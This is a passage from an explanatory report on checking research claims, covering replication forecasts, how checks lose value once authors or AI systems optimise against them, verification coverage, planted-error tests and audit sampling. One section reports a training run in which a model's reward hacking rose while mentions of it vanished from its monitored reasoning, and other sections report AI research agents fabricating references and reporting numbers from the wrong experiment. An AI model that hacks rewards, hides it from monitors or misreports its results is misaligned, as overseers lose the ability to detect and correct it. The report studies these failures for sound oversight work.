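Comparing fields by the easiest check would also have been misleading. Economics had the lowest estimated replication rate (43%) but nearly the highest rate of reproducing on the same data (70%). Education had the highest replication rate (63%) and the lowest reproduction rate (25%). The estimates are too uncertain to rank the fields properly, but they don't support using one measure as a substitute for the other.

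These correlations may understate how much carelessness matters. Data were available for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers, so authors who kept poor records probably dropped out of the comparison. The researchers also chose papers for the second check partly by whether they had passed the first, which probably distorts the correlation between the two checks. And a replication is an imperfect test of whether a claim is true. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that the replications typically had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. But the effects they found were on average less than half that size, so some true claims may have failed by chance.

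### Cheap forecasts that work better

Some cheap signals do predict replication. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, forecast replications from the original p-values and a statistical model of each field. In experimental economics, they estimate that a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has a 25% chance of replicating with the same sample size. At 0.01 the chance is 40%, and it takes a p-value below 0.00006 to reach 80%. (They stress that this does not make three-quarters of the findings at 0.05 false. Many probably reflect real but smaller effects.)

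They compared these forecasts with prediction markets in which academics had bet on 70 of the same replications. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the study replicated, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. The p-value forecasts scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220, so the p-value forecasts did about as well as the markets, though neither did much better than guessing.

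A p-value probably predicts replication better than a rerun of the code does, because it measures the strength of the evidence for the claim. The result of a rerun is evidence about the claim only if papers with sloppy code also tend to have weak evidence.

Automated forecasts have a mixed record. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three AI systems from SCORE that failed to separate claims that replicate from claims that don't. SCORE's human forecasters were right 76% to 78% of the time by the best measures. The Center for Open Science then ran a competition for teams using software to score claims by how likely they were to replicate. In the first round, the top-scoring fifth of claims replicated only 4 percentage points more often than the bottom fifth.

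Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* explains that the organisers let the teams train on those outcomes. In that round, 78% of the top fifth of claims replicated, against 33% of the bottom fifth. In the third round, the gap narrowed to 61% against 29%, and only 8 of 15 teams did better than forecasting 50% for every claim, according to Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. That round had just 41 claims, which came from a different project, on health behaviour. This suggests that software can learn useful warning signs from the results of hard checks, but that the signs may be less reliable in a new field.

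### When authors aim at the check

Most of this evidence comes from authors who weren't trying to pass the check. Statcheck, for example, did not exist when psychologists wrote the papers that Nuijten and colleagues examined. Once a check becomes routine, authors can run it themselves before submitting.

Suppose the authors of the careless papers in the editor's example do this. They repair whatever the checks flag and leave their main claims as they were. The table shows what happens as more of these papers pass:

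| Careless papers that pass | Failures among 2,000 papers | Chance of a false main claim after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 430 | 16.1% | 43.5% |
| 70% | 250 | 19.6% | 38.8% |
| 90% | 130 | 21.6% | 28.5% |
| 95% | 100 | 22.0% | 22.0% |

In the last row, careless papers pass as often as careful ones, so the result is no evidence about the main claim. The editor still has 440 papers with a false main claim, but 418 of them now pass, up from 253. The overall pass rate has risen from 79% to 95%, which could easily look like an improvement in quality. Passes lose their value as evidence sooner than failures do. When 70% of careless papers pass, a pass means little, but a failure is still a strong warning.

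The first part of this has happened at psychology journals. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares two journals that began using statcheck in peer review with two similar journals that didn't. Inconsistent p-values fell much more steeply in the journals that used it. This helps readers because more of the published p-values are right. But a consistent p-value in those journals is probably now weaker evidence that the author was careful, and the comparison did not cover whether anything else in the papers improved.

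A check can also make authors more careful, though how much this helps depends on what they do to pass. If half of careless authors respond to failing by redoing their work properly, the share of papers with a false main claim falls from 22% to 16%, even if passing no longer distinguishes good papers from bad ones.

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on creative thinking, which the test doesn't cover. When the unmeasured work matters a lot and people would do some of it anyway, a fixed salary may work better. But if the tasks help each other, rewarding one produces more of both. Cleaning a dataset properly, for example, improves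 both a paper's numbers and its interpretation. Tidying the reference list has no such wider benefit.

In the editor's example, checks could be worse than no checks if passing them takes time away from work on the main claims. If careless authors' main claims are then false 60% of the time instead of 50%, the share of all papers with a false main claim rises from 22% to 25%.

Announcing the checks can still be the right policy, as Edward Lazear showed in 2006 with an example about speeding. Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and speeding is worth $1 a mile to a driver. If the fine is $5 for each watched mile driven too fast and the police hide, the expected fine is 50 cents a mile, so the driver speeds everywhere. If they announce where they are, the driver slows down on those 10 miles. With a $20 fine, hiding works better, because the expected fine is $2 a mile and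 the driver obeys the limit on the whole road.

A journal that can check very little, and can only ask for corrections, is like the police with the $5 fine. If it announces that it will check references and numbers, authors will probably get them right. But the journal shouldn't use those checks to judge the rest of the paper, just as nobody would estimate how common speeding is from the 10 miles where drivers expect the police.

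### When an AI system trains on the check

AI developers often train models with rewards that a program calculates. The model tries many answers to a mathematics or programming problem, the program scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. This has worked very well for problems with checkable answers. But if the program applies the same checks that reviewers use later, training can have the same effect as the careless authors' repairs, on a much larger scale.

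The training might also improve the model's reasoning in general, which would improve its interpretations as well as its numbers. We can't tell from a high pass rate whether the model reasons better or has only learned to pass the checks. ScientistOne, for example, passed nearly all the easy checks, but an AI reviewer rejected most of its papers.

Even for AI systems not designed for these checks, the result of one easy check can poorly predict the result of another. In the audit by Meng and colleagues, DeepScientist fabricated the most references but nearly all its scores held up, while most of AI-Scientist-v2's scores did not, even though it fabricated no references. A person who invents references is probably careless with experiments too, but an AI system may handle references and experiments through separate components, so a fault in one need not affect the other.

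An accident at Google shows what can happen when training penalises a warning sign. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high mark through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

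| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who only searched the reasoning for such words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the signs in the solutions measure hacking well, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46.

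In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model's reasoning mentioned hacking roughly as often throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the mentions to stop, though it comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and the model was not writing research papers. Still, the reasoning was a useful warning sign until the penalty was applied to it. It then became misleading, which is worse than the loss of information in the editor's example.

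Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying that it avoids training directly against the monitors that check its models or using the monitors' outputs as a training signal. Mowshowitz suspects that indirect pressure may still make the models' reasoning harder to monitor. Choosing the model version that does best on a check is one form of that pressure.

### When a pass is still informative

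Passing the easy checks is still evidence about the hard claims if careless papers fail those checks more often than careful ones and also have more false main claims. The first condition is most plausible when authors could not have prepared for the check, as when a new program is run on old papers, which statcheck did in 2015. For new AI-written papers, reviewers could keep some checks private or choose them at random after submission. Developers would also have to avoid using the results to train models or choose between model versions.

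A check is also more informative if it's hard to pass without doing the research well. A tool can replace every fabricated reference without changing the argument. It's harder to make a weak result hold up across dozens of reasonable analyses that someone else chooses, and coding agents have made such checks easy to run. Even these checks wouldn't reveal a confounder that the data don't record, such as the type of hospital in the study of rapid tests.

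The second condition needs to be measured. Experts could judge the main claims of some papers that passed the easy checks and some that failed, without knowing which were which. If the true rates of false main claims were 16% and 43%, as in the editor's example, about 45 papers from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 20% and 28%, detecting it with the same probability would take about 440 papers from each group, and the check results would hardly be worth using to judge a single paper.

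The answer may soon be out of date. Each new version of an AI system may have had more training on the checks, so a link that experts measured on last year's papers could have disappeared. Until someone measures it again for the new version's papers, passing a check is good evidence for the claims it tested, but not for the interpretation.

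## How can the checked share of a paper be measured?

Readers of a partly checked paper need to know which claims somebody has checked and how much of the paper those claims make up. *Verification coverage* is the share of a paper's claims, counted or weighted, that somebody has checked to a stated standard. Software engineers have used a similar measure for decades, and their experience gives reason not to trust a single percentage.

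### What software testers count

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. *Test coverage* is the share of the program that the tests run. Take a program that charges $5 for a parcel, and $4 more if the parcel weighs over 2 kg or goes by express post. Engineers can measure coverage in several ways:

- *Statement coverage* counts the instructions that the tests run. One test with an ordinary 3 kg parcel runs them all, so statement coverage is already 100%.
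- *Branch coverage* requires every decision to go both ways. That takes another test, with an ordinary 1 kg parcel that avoids the extra charge.
- *Condition coverage* requires each part of a decision to be true in some test and false in another. Neither parcel went by express, so the engineer adds a 1 kg express parcel.

All three figures are now 100%. But if the programmer had written "2 kg or more" instead of "over 2 kg", every test would still pass, because no test parcel weighs exactly 2 kg. *Mutation testing* can find such gaps. A tool makes many copies of the program, puts one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. The share of faulty copies that fail at least one test is the *mutation score*. Here the copy with "2 kg or more" would pass every test, and the engineer would learn that a 2 kg parcel is missing from the tests.

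Ordinary code coverage counts all the code that tests run, even if no test checks the result. An engineer could delete every comparison with the right answer from the tests and still have 100% coverage. In 2011, David Schuler and Andreas Zeller proposed *checked coverage*, which counts only instructions that affect a value some test checks.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes measured how well coverage predicts the number of faults that tests catch. They assembled 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and used mutation testing to see how many planted faults each set caught. Among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted no better than simple ones. They recommended using coverage to find the parts of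 a program that need more tests, but not as a target.

Later studies disagree about how to interpret such results. René Just and colleagues reported in 2014 that tests which caught more planted faults also caught more of 357 real ones, even after allowing for coverage. Mike Papadakis and colleagues found in 2018 that this link was weak among test sets of equal size, although the sets that caught the most planted faults still caught significantly more real ones than random sets did. In 2020, Yiqun Chen and colleagues, including Holmes, objected that holding size fixed creates unrealistic comparisons. Low coverage is still informative, since a test can't find a fault in code it never runs.

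### From code to claims

Counting a paper's claims takes more judgment than counting instructions. In the invented antibiotic paper, suppose the AI system concludes that a drug blocking gene R's pump would make resistant infections treatable again. Auditors begin by listing the paper's other claims, and find 20. For each one they record what anybody has done to check it:

| Claim | Number | Check | Does the conclusion need it? |
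|---|---|---|---|
| References to earlier work | 8 | Confirmed that the works exist | No |
| Reported numbers and descriptions of the method | 7 | Reran the code and compared it with the text | No |
| Theorem about the model's errors | 1 | Proved it in Lean and compared the two statements | No |
| Deleting gene R makes resistant bacteria susceptible | 1 | None | Yes |
| Gene R works by pumping the drug out | 1 | None | Yes |
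| Resistant bacteria in patients rely on the same pump | 1 | None | Yes |
| A drug can block the pump at a safe dose | 1 | None | Yes |

The auditors have checked 16 of the 20 claims, but the checks differ in strength. Looking up a reference is the weakest, and a rerun is stronger but uses the author's own code and data. Only the Lean proof, together with the comparison of statements, tests the claim itself. Coverage is therefore 80% if any check counts, 40% if a claim must at least agree with the code, and 5% if somebody must have tested the claim itself. A coverage figure means little unless it comes with the standard used to calculate it.

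The auditors can also give important claims more weight:

weighted coverage = total weight of the checked claims / total weight of all claims

If each of the four unchecked claims counts ten times as much as a checked one, weighted coverage is 16/56, or 29%. If each counts three times as much, it is 16/28, or 57%. The weights are a matter of opinion, so the auditors should fix them before anyone checks anything. Otherwise they can easily find good reasons to give more weight to the claims that passed.

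Tracing what the conclusion depends on requires fewer arbitrary numbers. The auditors remove each claim in turn and ask whether the conclusion still follows. It still follows without any one of the 16 checked claims, but it needs all four unchecked claims. The checks therefore cover 0 of the 4 claims it needs and do nothing to support it. The conclusion could still be true. If each of the four claims has an 80% chance of being right and their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that all four are right.

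Some conclusions have more than one line of support. If two separate experiments each showed that gene R works as a pump, confirming either one would be enough. Auditors should record such alternatives, because a simple list of experiments would make both look necessary.

### Measures already in use

Several groups have defined measures of this kind for AI-written text. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that an AI research agent should record its report as a graph, with arrows leading from sources through steps of reasoning to claims. From the graph they calculate two shares:

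provenance coverage = claims with a complete path from their sources / all claims

provenance soundness = citations whose source supports the claim / all citations

In their example, an agent makes three claims about whether language models answer more accurately when they can look things up. Only one claim has a complete path, so provenance coverage is 33%. Only one of the four citations supports its claim strongly enough to pass, so provenance soundness is 25%. Publishing only one of these figures would be misleading. If the agent deleted the three failing citations, soundness would rise to 100%, but two of the three claims would still have no complete path.

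Rasheed and colleagues add two measures, the share of conflicts between sources that a report mentions and the minutes an expert needs to verify a claim. They call an agent auditable only if reviewers can verify its claims from the text, the graph and the cited sources, without repeating any experiments. That is a sensible aim for a literature review, but the antibiotic paper could get a perfect score based on a laboratory file whose results nobody has tried to reproduce.

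Small changes in a definition can greatly change the measured share. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) measures *claim coverage*, the share of sentences whose cited sources support everything in them. It also accepts sources cited a few sentences earlier or later. If a three-sentence paragraph has one citation at the end, to a source that supports all three sentences, claim coverage is 33% when each sentence needs its own citation, but 100% when a citation can serve sentences up to two places away. The looser rule suits the way people write, but figures from the two rules aren't comparable.

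Meng and colleagues use the *numerical Claim Provenance Rate*, which covers only numbers. When ScientistOne writes a paper, it tags each sentence that contains a number with a line in its experimental log. The rate is the share of numbers that match the tagged line to within 5%. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers (98.1%) matched. Many of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU", which the software wrongly counted as a result. Meng and colleagues checked all 12, concluded that at most two to four were real mismatches, and put the true rate at about 99%.

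That correction could only raise the rate, because it came from re-examining failures and not passes. The tolerance is also generous enough that a paper could pass while reporting an accuracy of 87.3% when the logged value is 83.2%, a difference large enough to reverse many comparisons between methods. And the result depends on the tag, which the system chooses itself. In one of the papers where AI-Scientist-v2 reported a different program's score, that score was a real result from an *ablation*, a test that changes or removes one component to measure its effect. A tag pointing to the ablation would have matched the reported score exactly.

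### The right number from the wrong experiment

This kind of error is common. The researchers behind *Beyond fabrication* found 53 numbers without proper support among the 211 they traced by hand. Only 6 of the 53 were missing from the agents' files. The other 47 were there, but belonged to a different experiment, quantity or run:

- One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its method. In the files, that number was a standard deviation from a different run.
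- Another reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the baseline had achieved it.
- A paper on quantum computing reported a multiplier of 1.57. The only match was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

Their checker first searches the agent's result files for entries that round to the reported number. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with each entry's label, and gives a higher score the more words they share. Finally, it repeats the search with up to ten *decoys*, slightly different numbers in the same sentence. It certifies the original number only if its score is high enough and exceeds every decoy's score.

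In one paper, an agent wrote that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", and no decoy scored as well, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting with a low score, so the checker did not certify the result.

The table shows what each stage adds. The last column gives the share of deliberately wrong numbers that each rule accepted in a separate test.

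| Rule | Certified, out of 211 | Wrongly certified | Supported numbers found | Wrong test numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number appears somewhere | 208 | 50 | 158 of 158 | 87.4% |
| The label also fits | 103 | 8 | 95 of 158 | 18.9% |
| It also beats every decoy | 85 | 7 | 78 of 158 | 1.3% |

Someone using the loosest rule could report that 99% of these numbers had passed a check. The strictest rule makes few mistakes, but it certifies only 40% of this sample, and that share is inflated because the researchers deliberately included extra certified numbers. They estimate that the rule certifies 23% of all the numbers in the papers they sampled.

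They also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence the human labellers saw. It accepted 95% of the supported numbers, but also 19 of the 47 numbers from the wrong source. On a subset of 129 numbers, Opus and the strict checker both accepted 52, and 51 of those were right. An auditor could therefore report two shares, one that both methods accept and a larger one that only the language model accepts.

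### Raising coverage without checking more

The simplest way to inflate coverage is to split easy claims. If the auditors of the antibiotic paper count the author, title, journal and year of each reference separately, the 8 references become 32 claims. Coverage then rises from 80% to 91% (40 of 44 claims) without any further checking. Weights can prevent this if the parts of a claim share its original weight.

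The list of claims can also change by accident. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had an AI agent turn each claim into a target and try to match it. According to *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a summary of their work, the agent ran 12 times on four papers and matched all 158 targets it recorded. But repeated runs split the same paper into different targets. An agent that both lists the claims and checks them can leave one out without anyone noticing, so a different person or system should make the list first.

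Dropping the claims that nobody could test also raises coverage. Without its four laboratory and drug claims, the antibiotic paper has coverage of 16 out of 16. A large audit of machine learning papers shows how much such choices matter in practice.

In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published an audit of all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. These were the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. AI agents listed each paper's claims, downloaded the code, models and data, ran what they could, and compared the results with the text. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that 92 papers had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers, and more than 80% in 8.

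Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* also gives 92 as the total, but 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) gives the same 34 and 8 out of 105 papers for which SAI completed a reproduction. The choice changes the percentages:

| Papers in the total | More than 40% of claims reproduced | More than 80% reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 92 with at least five testable claims | 37% | 9% |
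| 105 with a completed reproduction | 32% | 8% |
| All 168, counting every other paper as a failure | 20% | 5% |

The measured share depends even more on which claims are counted within each paper. 机器之心 reports that the median share of claims reproduced was 28% to 30%. When SAI left out experiments that the agents had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. The lower figure better measures how much of a paper SAI confirmed, while the higher one is closer to the success rate of the experiments SAI tried, which may not be typical. Rerunning a whole paper would cost about $8,900 at the median, over $100,000 each for 17 papers, and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive. The experiments that SAI could not run probably include many of the largest ones.

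Neither figure is the share of claims that are right. 程 writes that 58 of the 92 papers can no longer be reproduced, but that is the number that did not get above 40%. A paper with five claims would be among them if the agents had reproduced two and had no hardware for the other three. Some failures were more serious. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the model its authors released had 6.31% trained. A paper's main claim could be wrong even if its other nine claims were reproduced.

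Some claims can't be rerun because the code is missing. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent examine 100 randomly chosen papers from the conference. The agent retrieved code for 87 of them, but it found the code behind every result it traced for only 8. An auditor who left results without code out of the count could report excellent coverage for nearly any of the other papers. Dividing all the claims into confirmed, contradicted and untested, with a reason for each untested one, would be more informative.

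Counting a weak check as a full one has the same effect. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day challenge in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test 35,908 claims from 2,226 papers. An automatic judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, but the average paper had 16 claims, so one verified claim may be only about 6% of a paper's total. The judge counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so a claim's status could depend on whose check the organisers counted.

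Small-scale tests also earned credit. In one participant's logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a "toy-scale" test is worth one point and a verified claim is worth two. The participant used a generic test of whether a language model solves more problems when it gets several attempts, because many ICML papers make claims about better reasoning. That takes little effort, but it does not test any one paper's method. Scoring small tests lower is better than treating all checks alike, but two of them still earn as many points as one verified claim, even though no number of them would verify that claim.

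### Planting errors to test the check

Auditors often have to guess how strong a check is, but they can measure it by adapting mutation testing, which plants errors in programs to see whether tests catch them. Someone outside the checking team copies a paper with its code and data, plants an error in some of the copies, and sends all the copies through the usual checks. The share of planted errors that the checks catch measures their strength, as the mutation score does for software tests.

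Researchers have already done parts of this. Bianchi and colleagues planted mistakes to test their checker, and Litvak did the same to test AI reviewers. *Beyond fabrication* used altered numbers as planted errors, and the decoy stage cut wrong acceptances of them from 18.9% to 1.3%. On the sample that people had traced by hand, the stage made the checker no more accurate and led it to accept fewer supported numbers. The benefit didn't show in that sample because it contained few invented numbers.

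The result depends heavily on which errors people plant. If they plant only citations to invented works, a reference lookup would catch every one. Jeong's audit of AI agents' citations suggests a more realistic mix, in which most faulty citations lead to a real paper that does not support the claim. With errors in those proportions, a lookup would catch only about 4% to 6% of the faulty citations.

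Auditors can then discount each check by its result. For the antibiotic paper, assume that a lookup catches 5% of reference errors, the rerun and code comparison catch 70% of errors in numbers and methods, and the Lean check catches 95% of errors in theorems:

| Claims | Checked | Share of planted errors caught | Discounted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 references | 8 | 5% | 0.4 |
| 7 numbers and descriptions of method | 7 | 70% | 4.9 |
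| 1 theorem | 1 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 4 claims behind the conclusion | 0 | | 0 |
| All 20 | 16 | | 6.25 |

Discounted coverage is 6.25 out of 20, or 31%, compared with 80% by count. If errors were equally common in all 20 claims, the checks would catch about 31% of the errors.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain, a method Harlan Mills proposed for software in the 1970s. If checkers find 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%, and also find 7 real ones, those 7 are probably about 70% of the real errors, which leaves about 3 unfound. This works only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful because people tend to plant errors they would recognise themselves. Auditors could instead plant faults that experts have confirmed in earlier papers by the same AI system.

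Planted errors are hardest to use on claims that are hard to check, because whoever plants an error must know the right answer. For a laboratory finding, auditors could send a contract laboratory two tubes of bacteria labelled as lacking gene R, which protects bacteria from an antibiotic, when the bacteria in one tube still have it. If the laboratory reports that the antibiotic kills both samples, it has missed the planted error.

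The auditors may not know whether an interpretation is true, but they can edit the text to claim more than the evidence supports and see whether reviewers object. This measures how well reviewers detect overstatement, but not whether they can recognise a false explanation that fits all the data. When a paper claims that a finding will lead to new treatments, nobody yet knows whether the original claim or an altered version would be wrong.

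## How should scarce expert checks be spread over the claims?

To estimate the true error rate without selection bias, auditors have to give every claim a known, nonzero chance of being checked. The chances don't have to be equal. Auditors can check one reference in 80 and one interpretation in 200, as long as they choose at random within each group.

The UK Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British version of the international standard on audit sampling, requires financial auditors to give every item a chance of being selected. In statistical sampling, they must also know that chance. They can divide the items into groups, called *strata*, but may project the results from one stratum only to the rest of that stratum. Under this rule, a reviewer could not apply the error rate of a paper's reported numbers to its interpretations.

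The list that auditors sample from also has to be complete. *AS 2315*, the corresponding standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, notes that sampling the recorded items can't reveal the ones a company left out. To find unrecorded sales, an auditor might sample shipping documents instead. Similarly, sampling a paper's claims can't reveal an unreported experiment, so auditors would have to sample from the AI system's log of its runs.

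### Dividing a budget

Suppose an institute wants to know the error rate of 10,000 claims from 100 AI-written papers. As in the earlier example, 60% of the claims are easy to check, and 5% of those are wrong. The other 40% are hard to check, and 20% of those are wrong. The true error rate is therefore 11%. The institute has a budget of 500 units. An easy check uses 1 unit and a hard check uses 25.

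SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, the manual for a piece of survey software, gives the standard formula for getting the most accurate estimate from a fixed budget. The number of checks in each group should be proportional to

group's share of all claims × spread of verdicts / √(cost of one check)

The spread is the standard deviation of the verdicts, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a group with error rate p. If nearly all the claims in a group are right, the verdicts hardly vary and a few checks are enough. Because of the square root, a check that costs 25 times as much reduces a group's share of the checks by a factor of only 5. The formula gives

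- easy claims: 0.6 × 0.218 / 1 = 0.131
- hard claims: 0.4 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.032

The institute should therefore make about four easy checks for every hard one. Its budget of 500 units is enough for about 70 easy checks and 17 hard ones, with the hard checks using 425 units.

Each verdict is then weighted by the inverse of the claim's chance of selection. Each of the 70 easy claims stands for about 86 of the 6,000 easy claims, and each of the 17 hard ones for about 235 of the 4,000. If 4 of the easy claims and 3 of the hard ones are wrong, the estimate is 4 × 86 + 3 × 235 = 1,049 wrong claims, or 10.5%. Without the weights, it would be 7 in 87, or 8%, because easy claims make up 80% of the sample but only 60% of all claims.

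The table compares this plan with three others:

| How the institute spends its 500 units | Easy checks | Hard checks | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy claims only | 500 | 0 | 5% | 1.0 points |
| Half the money on each kind | 250 | 10 | 11% | 5.1 points |
| In proportion to the number of claims | 28 | 19 | 11% | 4.4 points |
| By the formula | 70 | 17 | 11% | 4.2 points |

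The first plan gives a precise but wrong answer, nearly always between 3% and 7%. The other plans are right on average, but even the best one has a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%. That is still much narrower than the worst-case bounds of 3% to 43% if nobody checks any hard claims. The institute would need about 2,200 units to reduce the standard error to 2 points.

With a budget below about 230 units, the first plan would come closer to the truth on average, because its bias of 6 points would be smaller than the sampling error of the other plans. But the institute could not know this without checking hard claims.

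The formula needs the spread of the verdicts, which the institute can only guess beforehand, but a bad guess does little harm here. If the institute assumed that hard claims are wrong only 5% of the time, it would make about 115 easy and 15 hard checks, and the standard error would be 4.3 points. Checking claims in proportion to the number in each group does nearly as well, with a standard error of 4.4 points. The survey-sampling text *Stratification* notes that this is also more accurate than drawing the same number of items without regard to groups, although here that would only raise the standard error to 4.6 points. By far the most important step is to check at least some randomly chosen hard claims.

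### Sampled claims that nobody can verify

Some of the 17 hard claims may turn out to be impossible to verify, perhaps because the data file is missing or no laboratory can get the right bacteria. Dropping these claims or swapping them for ones that are easier to check would bring back selection bias.

Under ISA 530, auditors who can't examine a selected item, for example because the company has lost the documents, must count it as a misstatement. They may first try a suitable alternative, such as checking whether a customer who didn't reply when asked to confirm a debt later paid it. They may replace an item only if the test doesn't apply to it, for example if they are testing whether payments were authorised and select a cheque that the company had properly cancelled. In an audit of research, auditors could likewise replace a sentence that turns out to contain no claim, but not a claim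 that would take too much work to check.

The American standard is a little more flexible. The PCAOB lets an auditor leave items unexamined if counting them all as misstated would not change the auditor's conclusion. If it would, the auditor should consider other ways of getting evidence. The auditor should also consider whether the reason the items can't be examined raises doubts about the managers' honesty. An AI system that kept complete logs of everything except its main experiment should raise similar doubts.

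Election officials have a related problem with missing ballots. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won. If the announced result is wrong, the audit has a guaranteed minimum chance of leading to a full hand count. Officials choose the ballots using a list of how many each container holds. If the list is wrong, they may look for the 142nd ballot in a container that holds only 140.

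Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, propose counting such a ballot in whatever way most weakens the evidence for the announced result, for instance as a vote for every loser at once. Suppose voters cast 23,000 ballots but the list contains only 22,371. Bañuelos and Stark prove that officials can draw random numbers up to 23,000 and assume the worst only about the ballots they draw and can't find, instead of giving each loser 629 extra votes before starting. The real ballot could not have weakened the evidence more than the imaginary one, so the audit is at least as strict as it would be with a correct list. The method requires an upper limit on the number of ballots cast. *MERGE* (2024), a proposed system for voting in person at remote locations, uses it for paper ballots that arrive late or get lost in the mail.

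The institute can treat claims the same way. Suppose that 3 of its 17 hard claims are wrong, 12 are right, and nobody can verify the other 2. The estimated error rate for all 10,000 claims is 10.5% if both unverifiable claims are right and 15.2% if both are wrong. Those two claims therefore add less than 5 points of uncertainty on top of the sampling error, compared with 40 points if nobody checks any hard claims.

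The institute should publish both figures because they serve different purposes. The 15.2% figure is safer for deciding whether to rely on the papers, but it is probably too high as an estimate of how many claims are false, since many unverifiable claims are merely badly documented. If half of the hard claims had no agreed test, as is common in conceptual research, the two figures would differ by about 20 points, and a larger sample would not narrow the gap.

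### Combining expert checks with AI verdicts

An AI reviewer could read all 4,000 hard claims for little money, but its verdicts would be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to use such verdicts without having to trust them. If a wrong claim counts as 1 and a right one as 0, then

estimated error rate = average AI verdict on all claims + average of (expert verdict − AI verdict) on a random sample

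Suppose 20% of the hard claims are wrong, and the AI reviewer flags half of the wrong ones and 2.5% of the right ones. It then flags 12% of the hard claims. A better-funded institute has experts check 100 randomly chosen hard claims. On average, the experts reject 20 of these and the AI flags 12. The correction is therefore 8 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 12% to 20%.

The experts' verdicts alone would give an estimate of 20%, with a standard error of 4.0 points. Adding the AI verdicts lowers the standard error to 3.4 points, as if the experts had checked 141 claims instead of 100. It falls because the experts and the AI agree on 88% of the claims, so the difference between their verdicts varies less than the experts' verdicts do.

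A bad AI reviewer can make the estimate less precise. One that flagged 30% of the claims at random would raise the standard error to 6.1 points. Later versions of the method therefore multiply the AI verdicts by a weight, which is 0 if the AI is useless. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the AI is biased. But choosing a good weight takes data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, for normally distributed data, the AI verdicts help only if their correlation with the expert verdicts exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert checks. This threshold is 0.10 for 100 checks and 0.26 for 17.

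The method fails if the experts don't choose their sample at random. Song and colleagues showed this with house-price data for which they knew all the true values. When they made expensive houses more likely to enter the sample, every version of the method they tried gave biased results, and so did an analysis that ignored the predictions. AI verdicts on every claim therefore can't correct the bias in a sample of hard claims that experts picked for convenience.

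The correction also fails if the AI has trained on the expert verdicts used to correct it, because it then looks more accurate on those claims than on the others. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time for three of the four quantities estimated. An institute that uses its old expert verdicts to improve its AI reviewer therefore needs new ones for the correction.

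To compare AI systems, experts should check a random sample from each one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a correction may work for one model and not for another. For example, an AI reviewer might miss more errors in papers from a system that writes more persuasively.

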